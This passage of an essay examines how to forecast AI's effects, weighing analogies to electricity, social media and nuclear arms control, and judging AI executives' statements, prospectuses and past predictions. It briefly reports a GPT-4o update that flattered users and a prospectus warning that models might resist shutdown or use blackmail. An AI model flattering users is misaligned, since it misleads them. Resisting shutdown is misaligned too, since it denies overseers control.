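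Critics also dispute what kind of technology AI is. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, is mainly concerned with superintelligent AI and the changes it might bring. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it useful to picture AI as a humanlike intelligence, now or in the future they foresee. Both sides could accept all of David's history and still disagree. Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as a separate dispute from what AI will be able to do, but the two are hard to separate in this exchange, because an AI that could do a manager's job would also be better at speeding its own diffusion.

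The length of the lag is also less certain than the story suggests. Kishtainy reports that steam was already powering British industry in the late eighteenth century but raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, and that computing raised it faster than steam had. He expects AI to be faster still, though without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict. Even if the lag were fixed at forty years, a forecaster would have to decide which year to count from. A San Francisco Fed (2026) timeline comparing electricity with AI puts the start of electricity's commercial phase around 1880 and its transformation of factories around 1920. It puts the start of AI's commercial phase around 1990 and has question marks in place of the later date. Counting forty years from 1990 gives 2030, while counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2062.

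Figures on adoption support both camps. Narayanan's slides report that 40% of American adults use generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but that it accounts for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Reaching 40% within a few years of ChatGPT's release is very fast compared with electric light in 1899. The small share of working hours fits the slower account, since people seem to have added AI to their existing jobs, much as mill owners attached a motor to the old shafts. The figures come from 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks unaided, so they may understate current use.

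The early evidence on output was also modest. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to employment records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours about two years after ChatGPT appeared. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues saw only early signs of higher productivity. They also show that electricity offers more than one precedent. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it spread, and the effect faded once everyone had one. The dynamo, which generates electric power, had a longer-lasting effect because it kept prompting further inventions. They add the microscope as a tool that makes research itself more productive. Forecasters will therefore expect a temporary boost from AI if they compare it to the light bulb, but decades of new discoveries if they compare it to the microscope.

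People who expect explosive growth in the 2030s would also have predicted modest results this early, so such results don't confirm Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The two seem to recognise this problem. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, since one product should hardly change anyone's view of how AI will develop overall. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute their view. A better test would be whether the share of work done with AI keeps rising quickly, and whether companies that reorganise around it outperform their competitors.

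### Social media and the competition for attention

Tristan Harris argues that we can already tell the outcome from AI companies' incentives. His argument relies on a causal chain in social media, and each link needs its own evidence. Advertisers paid social media companies for access to users' attention, so the companies designed their products to hold it. Their software learned to promote whatever kept people looking, and much of that material was divisive or bad for the people who saw it.

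The early links are well supported. For several years from 2017, Facebook's ranking system counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes, because strong reactions kept people engaged. During the 2020 US election campaign, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced the usual feed with a chronological one for a random group of users. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, so the ranking software was good at holding attention. But the change had no detectable effect on political polarisation over three months.

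Another experiment found clearer harm. The economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid a random group of American users to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left became slightly happier and less polarised on political issues, though they knew less about the news. Both results can be right, because leaving a platform is a bigger change than reordering its posts. Neither experiment could measure what a decade of use does to a whole society, but the evidence linking attention to social harm is still weaker than Harris's account implies.

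The main difference with AI is that its developers have earned money mainly from subscriptions and from fees charged to businesses that build on their models. An extra hour on Facebook brought in more advertising revenue, whereas an extra hour of conversation under a flat AI subscription uses computing power and brings in no revenue directly. If selling attention caused the harm, that cause was largely absent from AI at first.

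In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans, the pressure Schneier had predicted from the history of the platforms. Subscriptions can also reward a company for making a chatbot that pleases people, since pleased customers renew. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off before the launch. It launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it.

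That episode closely resembles the early history of social media, in which a company optimises for approval and gets something worse than it intended. It ended differently because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Flattery was easy to see in screenshots, and customers complained. A slower effect, such as growing loneliness, would be harder to notice. In a four-week experiment with 981 people in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that heavier users of a chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

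Bartha's point about essential differences has to be applied separately to each conclusion people draw from the same precedent. Advertising is critical to the prediction that AI products will harm their users by competing for attention. It matters much less to the prediction that companies will release AI before it is safe, because the supposed cause there is fear of losing ground to a rival, and subscription businesses have rivals too. Research on Facebook feeds gives little support to this second prediction, because the studies measured the effects of a product, not how its makers decided when to launch it.

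### Nuclear weapons, racing and inspection

People cite the atomic bomb as a precedent both for a race that nobody could leave and for rivals who managed to restrain themselves. Both happened, but they had different causes.

American work on the atomic bomb began in earnest because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, but almost nobody followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July. So the race started from a mistaken belief about a rival and continued after the mistake was discovered, because the United States was still at war with Japan and had an enormous investment to justify. The Soviet Union, which had reason to fear an American monopoly, tested its own bomb in 1949.

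Fear of what a rival would do if it alone had a decisive weapon is clearly part of the AI race, at least between governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, refused to pause because China would not. But AI companies also compete for customers. The bomb had a single buyer and earned no revenue, whereas an AI company that slows down loses sales every month. Companies would therefore keep racing even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other. However, a government can order its own companies to slow down together, while no one could give that order to the United States and the Soviet Union.

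The lesson about restraint is more encouraging. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But restraint came slowly. The United States proposed international control in 1946, and the first treaty restricting tests came only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Restraint can also lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

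Verification contributed to this partial success because governments were readier to accept limits when they could check that others kept them. It works partly because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and give off radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as enough for a possible bomb. Its inspectors compare a country's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor stores between visits. They can also infer something about the uranium's purpose from its enrichment level, since most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3–5% and weapons usually need about 90%.

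The natural counterpart in AI is the specialised chip. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, very few companies can make them, and the data centres that house them are large and draw a great deal of power. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could then take a sample of chips and check the snapshots against the developer's own account of its training runs. Suppose that a company secretly uses 1% of a country's registered chips for a forbidden run, and that inspectors examine 300 registered chips at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the offending chips is

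1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

So inspectors wouldn't need to look at every chip, provided that nobody can tamper with the snapshots and every chip is on the register. The second condition is far from met. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq, which ran a secret enrichment programme before 1991 while they checked the material it had declared.

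Other properties of uranium have no counterpart in chips. The same chip can train a dangerous model or a weather forecast, and no physical measurement distinguishes the two uses the way enrichment level does for uranium. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it and run it elsewhere without removing the original, while stolen plutonium is missing from the stock. The computing power needed for a given capability also keeps shrinking, much faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months (plausibly five to fourteen). If it keeps halving every eight months, a capability that takes 64,000 chips today would take 1,000 in four years.

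These differences matter less for some agreements than for others. Counting chips could help enforce a temporary limit on the largest training runs, because those runs will need vast numbers of chips for some time. It is much less suited to permanently keeping everyone from having an existing capability, which is closer to what the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons tries to do. In a 2023 report comparing the two fields, Mauricio Baker was fairly hopeful. He judged that preparation could make the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements no harder than those nuclear negotiators had managed, but only if governments developed ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets and began building an inspection system before they needed it. The AI company employees who signed the appeal of July 2026 were in effect asking the US government to start that work. The nuclear precedent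 therefore supports predicting that limits on AI are much more likely to hold if inspection is already possible when governments decide they want limits.

### Tests of forecasting by analogy

Weighing causes case by case leaves a lot to the forecaster's judgment. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who compiled the flawed list of 26 environmental alarms, had earlier tested a more disciplined way of using analogies. In their procedure, described in a working paper (Green and Armstrong, 2004), experts list as many similar past situations as they can and rate how closely each resembles the new one. They then match each past outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. An administrator derives the forecast from their answers, for instance by taking the outcome of the closest match. The procedure makes it harder to ignore contrary evidence, such as when an expert feels sure that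 a strike will end in victory but the most similar one ended in a compromise.

In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Green and Armstrong reported how experts did when they used this procedure on eight real conflicts. Green and Armstrong knew the outcomes but hoped the participants did not. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a press release about a companion study, lists the cases, which included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover bid, artists demanding public money, football players seeking a larger share of the gate and a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria. Participants chose among three to six possible decisions. The companion study collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from undergraduates, all using unaided judgment.

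| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Undergraduates, unaided | 29% |
| Experts, unaided | 32% |
| Experts, structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Unaided expertise was of very little use. Forecasts from experts with less than five years' experience were right 36% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more. Green and Armstrong also measured confidence, by asking the experts how likely they would have been to change their forecasts if they had spent longer on them. The 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and the 35 low-confidence ones 41%. That 13-point gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, even if every forecast was independent, so it could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that confidence was no guide to accuracy than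 that confident forecasts were less accurate.

The structured procedure cut the error rate from 68% to 54%, and to 40% in the best group, experts who could recall two analogies and had lived through the closest one. Letting experts collaborate did not help. The 40% figure needs some care because experts were not randomly assigned to the best group. Those in it may have known more about that kind of conflict, or may have been given conflicts that were easier to predict. Green had also found that role-playing, in which people act out the parties to a conflict, reduced forecast error by 47%, so analogies were not obviously the best tool even for these problems. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* lists structured analogies as one of only two fully disclosed methods shown to predict conflicts better than guessing, but much of the evidence comes from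 the people who devised the method.

The experiments can't show how well analogies predict decades of technological change. Each conflict involved a few parties and ended in one of a handful of decisions that the researchers had listed in advance. Strikes and takeover bids are common, so an expert could often remember several. Anyone forecasting AI's economic effects has only a few technologies to compare it with, and most writers think of the same ones. Forecasts in the experiments were most accurate when the expert had direct experience of the closest analogy. No forecaster has that experience of electrification, because the people who redesigned steam-powered mills are all dead.

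Direct experience is easier to find for social media. Harris worked at Google and Belli at Twitter, and both saw how companies behave when safety conflicts with growth. That experience is relevant to predicting what an AI company will decide, and Green and Armstrong tested the same sort of question. Whether two laboratories will agree to delay a product by a given date, or whether a company will accept outside inspectors, is far more like the takeover bid and distribution deal they studied than like the electrification of industry. A forecaster could use their procedure unchanged for such questions, ideally with several people who had taken part in similar negotiations and who wrote down their analogies separately.

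## What an executive's public statement is evidence of

Executives know more than outsiders about their companies' models and plans, but the same executive may tell investors and regulators different things. Some of these statements are much better evidence than others.

### Five kinds of statement

Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, has supplied recent examples of all five kinds.

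A *dated prediction* is a public claim that something checkable will happen by a stated time. Sarma and colleagues report that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a prediction could be based on what a company has seen in its own laboratory. But a near date also makes the company's shares and jobs more attractive, so investors and recruits are part of the audience even for a letter to officials.

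A *target* concerns the company's own work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, identifies Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems build their own successors. A target shows where a company is putting its people and money, and the company can help make it come true. Managers also set targets to motivate staff or unsettle rivals, so a target date may be earlier than the date they expect.

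A *stated motive* is the reason a leader gives in public for what the company does. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he and his co-founders had wanted powerful technology to benefit humankind, and he spoke of losing his father to a disease that later became curable. Such a motive matters a great deal to recruits, but outsiders can hardly check it, because the same conduct usually fits several motives.

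The same message contained a *commitment*, a public promise about the company's own future conduct. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei's pledge to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. Regulators who believe such a promise may see less need for a law, and rivals may be more willing to slow down. A forecaster learns most from a commitment when outsiders could see the company break it, but this one leaves Anthropic to decide when it is confident.

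A *warning* describes a harm that may come. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning gives a time frame, but "could be capable" makes it hard to prove wrong. Its obvious audience is governments, though customers may also take it to mean that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

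One sentence can contain several kinds of statement. A leader who says, "We will build AGI by 2029, because China will do it otherwise", is giving a target, a motive and a prediction about China. A forecaster should weigh each separately.

### How far a statement should move a forecast

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A forecaster updates the odds of the claim by multiplying them by this ratio.

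Suppose a leader would announce "AGI soon" with probability 0.9 if AGI were near and 0.6 if it weren't, because the announcement helps with fundraising either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The announcement moves someone who began at even odds to 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. Someone who began at 10% moves only to about 14%.

Silence from the same leader would be much stronger evidence. Its probability is 0.1 if AGI is near and 0.4 if it isn't, a ratio of 0.25, which would lower a 50% estimate that AGI is near to 20%. Rare doubts from an enthusiast, or rare optimism from a pessimist, are therefore worth more attention than that person's usual statements.

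The ratio also depends on which claim is being tested. If the leader would say "AGI soon" with probability 0.9 before a fundraising round and 0.3 at other times, the statement has a ratio of 3 for the claim that the company is about to raise money, which makes it better evidence of fundraising than of AGI arriving soon.

Nobody knows these probabilities for any real executive, but a forecaster can estimate them roughly from how often the person has made similar announcements that turned out wrong. Even a guess is useful, because making one requires asking what the executive would have said if the claim were false.

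### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information, but it carries less the more the speaker's and listener's interests differ.

In a simple version of their model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Let 0 mean that AGI is very far off and 1 that it is imminent. The executive knows the number and wants the listener's estimate of it to be too high by a fixed amount, *b*. The listener wants an accurate estimate. Precise reports can't be credible, because if the listener believed them, the executive would always add *b* to the true number, and the listener would learn to subtract it.

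Vague reports can still inform the listener. If *b* is 0.1, the most informative stable arrangement has two messages, "far" for values below 0.3 and "near" for values above it. The listener estimates the middle of the range reported, which is 0.15 for "far" and 0.65 for "near". An executive who knows that the truth is exactly 0.3 would like the listener to believe 0.4. Both estimates are equally far from 0.4, so the executive has no reason to prefer either message. At any other value, lying would make the executive worse off. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no informative arrangement is stable, and the listener learns nothing.

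So a forecaster who thinks that a chief executive has a moderate interest in exaggeration can learn something from "AGI is near", but little more from "AGI will arrive in 2028". The model assumes one listener and one conversation, but executives have several audiences, and a claim that attracts investors may alarm regulators. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a public statement to two audiences can be credible even when neither would have believed it in private, because the speaker would want to mislead them in opposite directions.

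A *costly signal* is an act or statement that would burden someone who doesn't hold the belief it expresses. The burden is evidence of the belief only if it would deter people without that belief. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree shows ability only because studying is harder for less able people. Likewise, a delay that costs every AI company a billion dollars shows concern about safety only if companies without that concern wouldn't accept the delay.

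OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would not list its shares that year because of safety concerns, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Waiting may have cost OpenAI fairly little, since in November it reportedly secured about $11 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company might also have waited because it expected a poor price for its shares.

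### Speeches and documents with legal force

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement contains an important falsehood or leaves out an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A 1995 law shields many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

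Knowingly lying in testimony to Congress is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, but it is hard to show that a person didn't believe their own forecast. The threat of prosecution is therefore a much better reason to trust testimony about what a company has already done than testimony about the year 2030.

OpenAI hasn't yet published a prospectus, so its section on risks is still private. The company submitted a confidential draft in May 2026 and announced it the following month because it expected the news to leak (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). Anthropic published its prospectus in the autumn of 2026, so readers can compare it with what Amodei says in speeches.

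Anthropic's IPO filing has 93 pages on risks out of 335, while the prospectus of SpaceX, which also develops AI, has 38 out of more than 250. Anthropic acknowledges that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that models might resist being shut down, or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company can't promise that its safeguards will work or that rivals will adopt similar ones, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

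These admissions are weak evidence that a company considers a risk serious. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A company can get into trouble for omitting a risk but rarely for including one, so its lawyers include almost everything. If they list a risk 95% of the time when the company thinks it is serious and 85% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

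How the company words a risk may reveal more. Thezvi found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the filing attributes the warning of catastrophe to researchers and policymakers. In September Amodei gave such a warning in his own name and put a date on it. Either he exaggerates in his essays or the company understates the risk in its prospectus, and we can't tell which from the text alone. The prospectus may be milder because lawyers remove claims they can't support and because a company selling shares wants to look like a normal business.

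The difference over slowing down is easier to use in a forecast. On listing day Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and to resist business pressure. According to thezvi, Anthropic commits in the prospectus to admitting outside evaluators but treats a wider slowdown as something the whole industry would have to do together. Anthropic also claims there that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would hold back a model it thought unsafe but wouldn't fall behind to set an example. A forecaster should expect the narrower conduct, because it matches the prospectus, over which shareholders could sue.

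A prospectus is most reliable on figures and contracts. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* highlights the company's caution that revenue won't keep growing at comparable rates, but this gives investors very little information, because another thirteenfold rise would bring nine-month revenue to about $440 billion.

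### Why executives warn of catastrophe

Some people think the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Others share Andreessen's suspicion that the executives want regulation to protect them from competitors. Altman gave this theory some support in May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could go badly wrong and proposed a new agency to license the most capable models.

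Most heads of the largest technology companies have played down the dangers of AI. If warnings were simply good for business, they should have issued them too. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought them overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. The main exception is Elon Musk, who has issued warnings.

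This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but it doesn't rule out the more modest theory that some start-ups promoted fear of AI because it helped them. Microsoft could sell AI to its existing customers, while a start-up with no revenue had to persuade investors and scientists that its research might matter more than anything else in the world. A frightening story about AI can persuade them of that.

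Some founders, however, voiced their fears before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind, described AI in 2011 as his number one risk for the century. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. A few months later he emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public only through a lawsuit years later, so Altman wasn't writing for the public. But even without a product, he had a reason to persuade Musk, who feared AI and was rich enough to pay for a laboratory. Musk became one of OpenAI's main early funders.

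Altman later sounded less worried. In 2023 he said that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the future of AI doesn't mention extinction. He may have learned something reassuring from working with the models. Critics note that the fear faded once OpenAI no longer needed it to raise money. OpenAI also joined Google and Meta in opposing a California safety bill in 2024. This is evidence against the view that it wanted regulation to protect itself, although OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal, and a company may well want only the rules that suit it.

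Amodei's warnings are harder to dismiss as convenient. He published his call for a slower pace two months before the listing, and Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although for refusing to allow some military uses of its models rather than for warning of disaster.

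Such statements can also benefit the company. Amodei has said that businesses want models they can control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025), so a reputation for caution helps sales. An industry-wide slowdown would also help any company that had fallen behind, and thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

On balance, the record suggests that several founders were sincerely afraid of AI and also saw that the fear could be useful. It is much weaker evidence about whether they are right. Altman may have believed everything he said in 2015 and been mistaken. The warnings are also poor evidence that a company will stop, because people who thought AI might kill everyone founded companies to build it.

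### Two studies of executives' essays

Two researchers have used *critical discourse analysis* to look for patterns in what AI leaders write. This method examines how the wording of a text supports someone's power or interests.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025 by four chief executives and three investors. The "doctrine" is his name for an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled sentences as supporting or opposing it and counted the labels per 1,000 words, giving the more forceful kinds double weight. He then subtracted the opposing score from the supporting one to get each text's net score.

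The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Both of Andreessen's were extreme and one-sided in its favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily the other way. Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. The writers most often responded to worries about AI by acknowledging them, but frequently only as a lead-in to more technology. Enthusiasm for the doctrine grew after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and so did the differences between writers.

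Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, read just two essays closely, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, both from the autumn of 2024. He found the same four moves in each:

- the author disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies;
- AGI appears as the next stage of history, when in fact particular companies chose to build it;
- the author concedes a risk, and the optimism absorbs it;
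- the company seems essential to the good future, although the author hardly mentions it as a business.

Altman and Amodei differ in style and in their attitude to risk, and their companies compete, so Barkett argues that their essays are alike partly because the two hold the same position. If he is right, almost anyone in that position would write such an essay, whether or not its optimism was justified. The optimism is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

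The evidence for this is thin. Two essays can't show what leaders in general write, and Barkett had no comparable company outside the pattern to test the claim against. He accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance. He also grants that one can read the essays as ordinary signals to investors and regulators, though he considers that reading incomplete.

Pérez-Urbina's sample includes the same two essays, but he classes Altman's as strongly in favour of the doctrine and Amodei's as "benign" optimism, tempered by counterarguments and by proposals that don't depend on technology. He and Barkett differ largely because of their methods. Pérez-Urbina counts sentences, so Amodei gets credit for every risk he admits, while Barkett asks whether the admission changes the conclusion and decides that it doesn't. Both approaches depend heavily on one reader's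 judgment. Pérez-Urbina chose the weights himself and describes his scores as rough guides. He also excluded interviews and short posts, so Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis don't appear in his sample.

Neither study checked whether what the leaders wrote was true. Pérez-Urbina's results suggest that the occasion affects what an executive says, since Amodei's sober 2023 remarks were for a government summit on AI safety and his hopeful 2024 essay was for the general public. Anyone who quotes one text as an executive's "real view" should also look for one written for different readers.

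### Spending as a statement

Sarma and colleagues treat investment as an implicit forecast. They put annual spending on AI infrastructure by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion, based on plans for 2025. Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge and the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. Companies do not spend on today's scale just to support what their executives say in public.

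Anthropic's contracts are a costly signal that it expects enormous demand. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists a deal with Amazon worth at least $110 billion by 2036 and one with SpaceX's AI business for up to $120.5 billion. Much of the cost is fixed, while customers mostly pay for what they use, so disappointing growth could push the company towards default.

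However, a company can expect enormous demand for AI without expecting AGI. It could justify the same contracts by expecting AI to become an ordinary tool in every office. Sarma and colleagues point out that it might also spend because falling behind a rival would be worse than wasting the money. They add that the largest technology companies have few other investments as attractive.

Their other objection is that the evidence is circular. The companies that make the boldest forecasts often spend the most, and they use the forecasts to justify the spending. The spending then seems to confirm the forecasts, but an outsider who treats the two as separate evidence is counting the same opinion twice.

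A company's investors may also be its suppliers. When Anthropic listed, it sold $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Anthropic buys computing from Alphabet's Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, and rents Nvidia's chips, so part of what these suppliers invest may come back to them as sales. Their investment shows confidence in Anthropic, but it is weaker confirmation than the same sum from an investor that sells nothing to Anthropic.

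### Why five executives are not five witnesses

If five chief executives all say that AGI is near, it is tempting to count five pieces of evidence. That would be right only if their mistakes were independent. Suppose that *n* people each estimate when AGI will arrive, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

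*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *n* = 5 and *r* = 0.8, the five executives count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent witnesses. Adding more executives can't raise this number above 1/*r*, which here is 1.25. If the correlation were only 0.2, five executives would count as about 2.8 independent witnesses.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI executives, and 0.8 is only an illustration. There are good reasons to think *r* is high. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, researchers at the different companies read the same papers and still move between them, and the companies seek money from many of the same investors. But the wide spread that Pérez-Urbina found suggests *r* is well below 1.

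Five independent announcements like the "AGI soon" with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and move a forecaster from 50% to 88%. As a rough rule, replacing the exponent 5 with 1.2 gives a multiplier of about 1.6 and a forecast of 62%, hardly more than the 60% after one announcement. Even 62% is too high if all the executives exaggerate in the same direction, because the formula describes how random errors cancel, and a shared exaggeration doesn't cancel.

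At a correlation of 0.8, a sixth chief executive would raise the count only from 1.19 to 1.20. Someone equally accurate whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it by one, if the forecaster gave that person's estimate its proper weight. This person might be an academic with no industry money, or a customer who has measured what the models do in its own offices.

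## How executives' dated predictions turned out

One way to judge an executive's next prediction is to look up the earlier ones. Scoring them fairly takes some care, because executives make most predictions in interviews and rarely say how to check them.

### Rules for a fair score

Five rules remove most of the room for argument:

- Quote the exact words. "AI may do this" and "AI will do this" are different forecasts.
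- Count the deadline from the day the person spoke.
- Decide what would count as success before looking at the outcome.
- Collect every dated prediction the person made, including those that came true.
- Mark each one "on time", "late" or "not reached", and leave it open until the deadline passes.

The last rule matters because a late forecast can still be informative. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 no such machines existed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) marks both forecasts "closed", although the first was right about what computers would eventually do at chess.

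That archive also shows why the fourth rule is needed. Its maker, whom The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* identifies as Patrick Grady, has collected 37 forecasts made between 1958 and 2026. He closes an entry only if events have refuted the forecast or its author has retracted it, and he excludes forecasts that come true. The success rate among closed entries is therefore zero however good the forecasters were, so the archive can't be used to work out how often people are right. Grady says he means neither to ridicule nor to vindicate anyone, and the archive is still a useful source of quotations.

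Even the number of failed predictions depends on the compiler's rules. One version of Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* counts every statement and lists 44 misses by 30 people. Another allows one entry per person and lists 23 people, all but one of whom expected AI too soon. This imbalance is partly a product of the method, because a claim that something will happen by 2025 can fail only if the event comes late or never, and people who doubt that AI will do something seldom set a deadline.

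The annual State of AI Report provides a more complete record. Each edition ends with predictions for the following year, and its writers grade all of them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. They grade their own predictions, so the grades may be too generous. Still, an archive of only the 23 misses would make the same forecasters appear never to have been right.

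Nobody has published a complete track record of predictions by the heads of AI companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) comes closer than the lists of failures because it includes successes, but it selects "the loudest" predictions. By September 2026, it had settled five of its eleven predictions and marked one a hit. The predictions below are also well known, so they show how particular forecasts failed or succeeded but are weaker evidence of any executive's overall accuracy.

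### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei made his best-known dated prediction on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He expected that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the result was secure.

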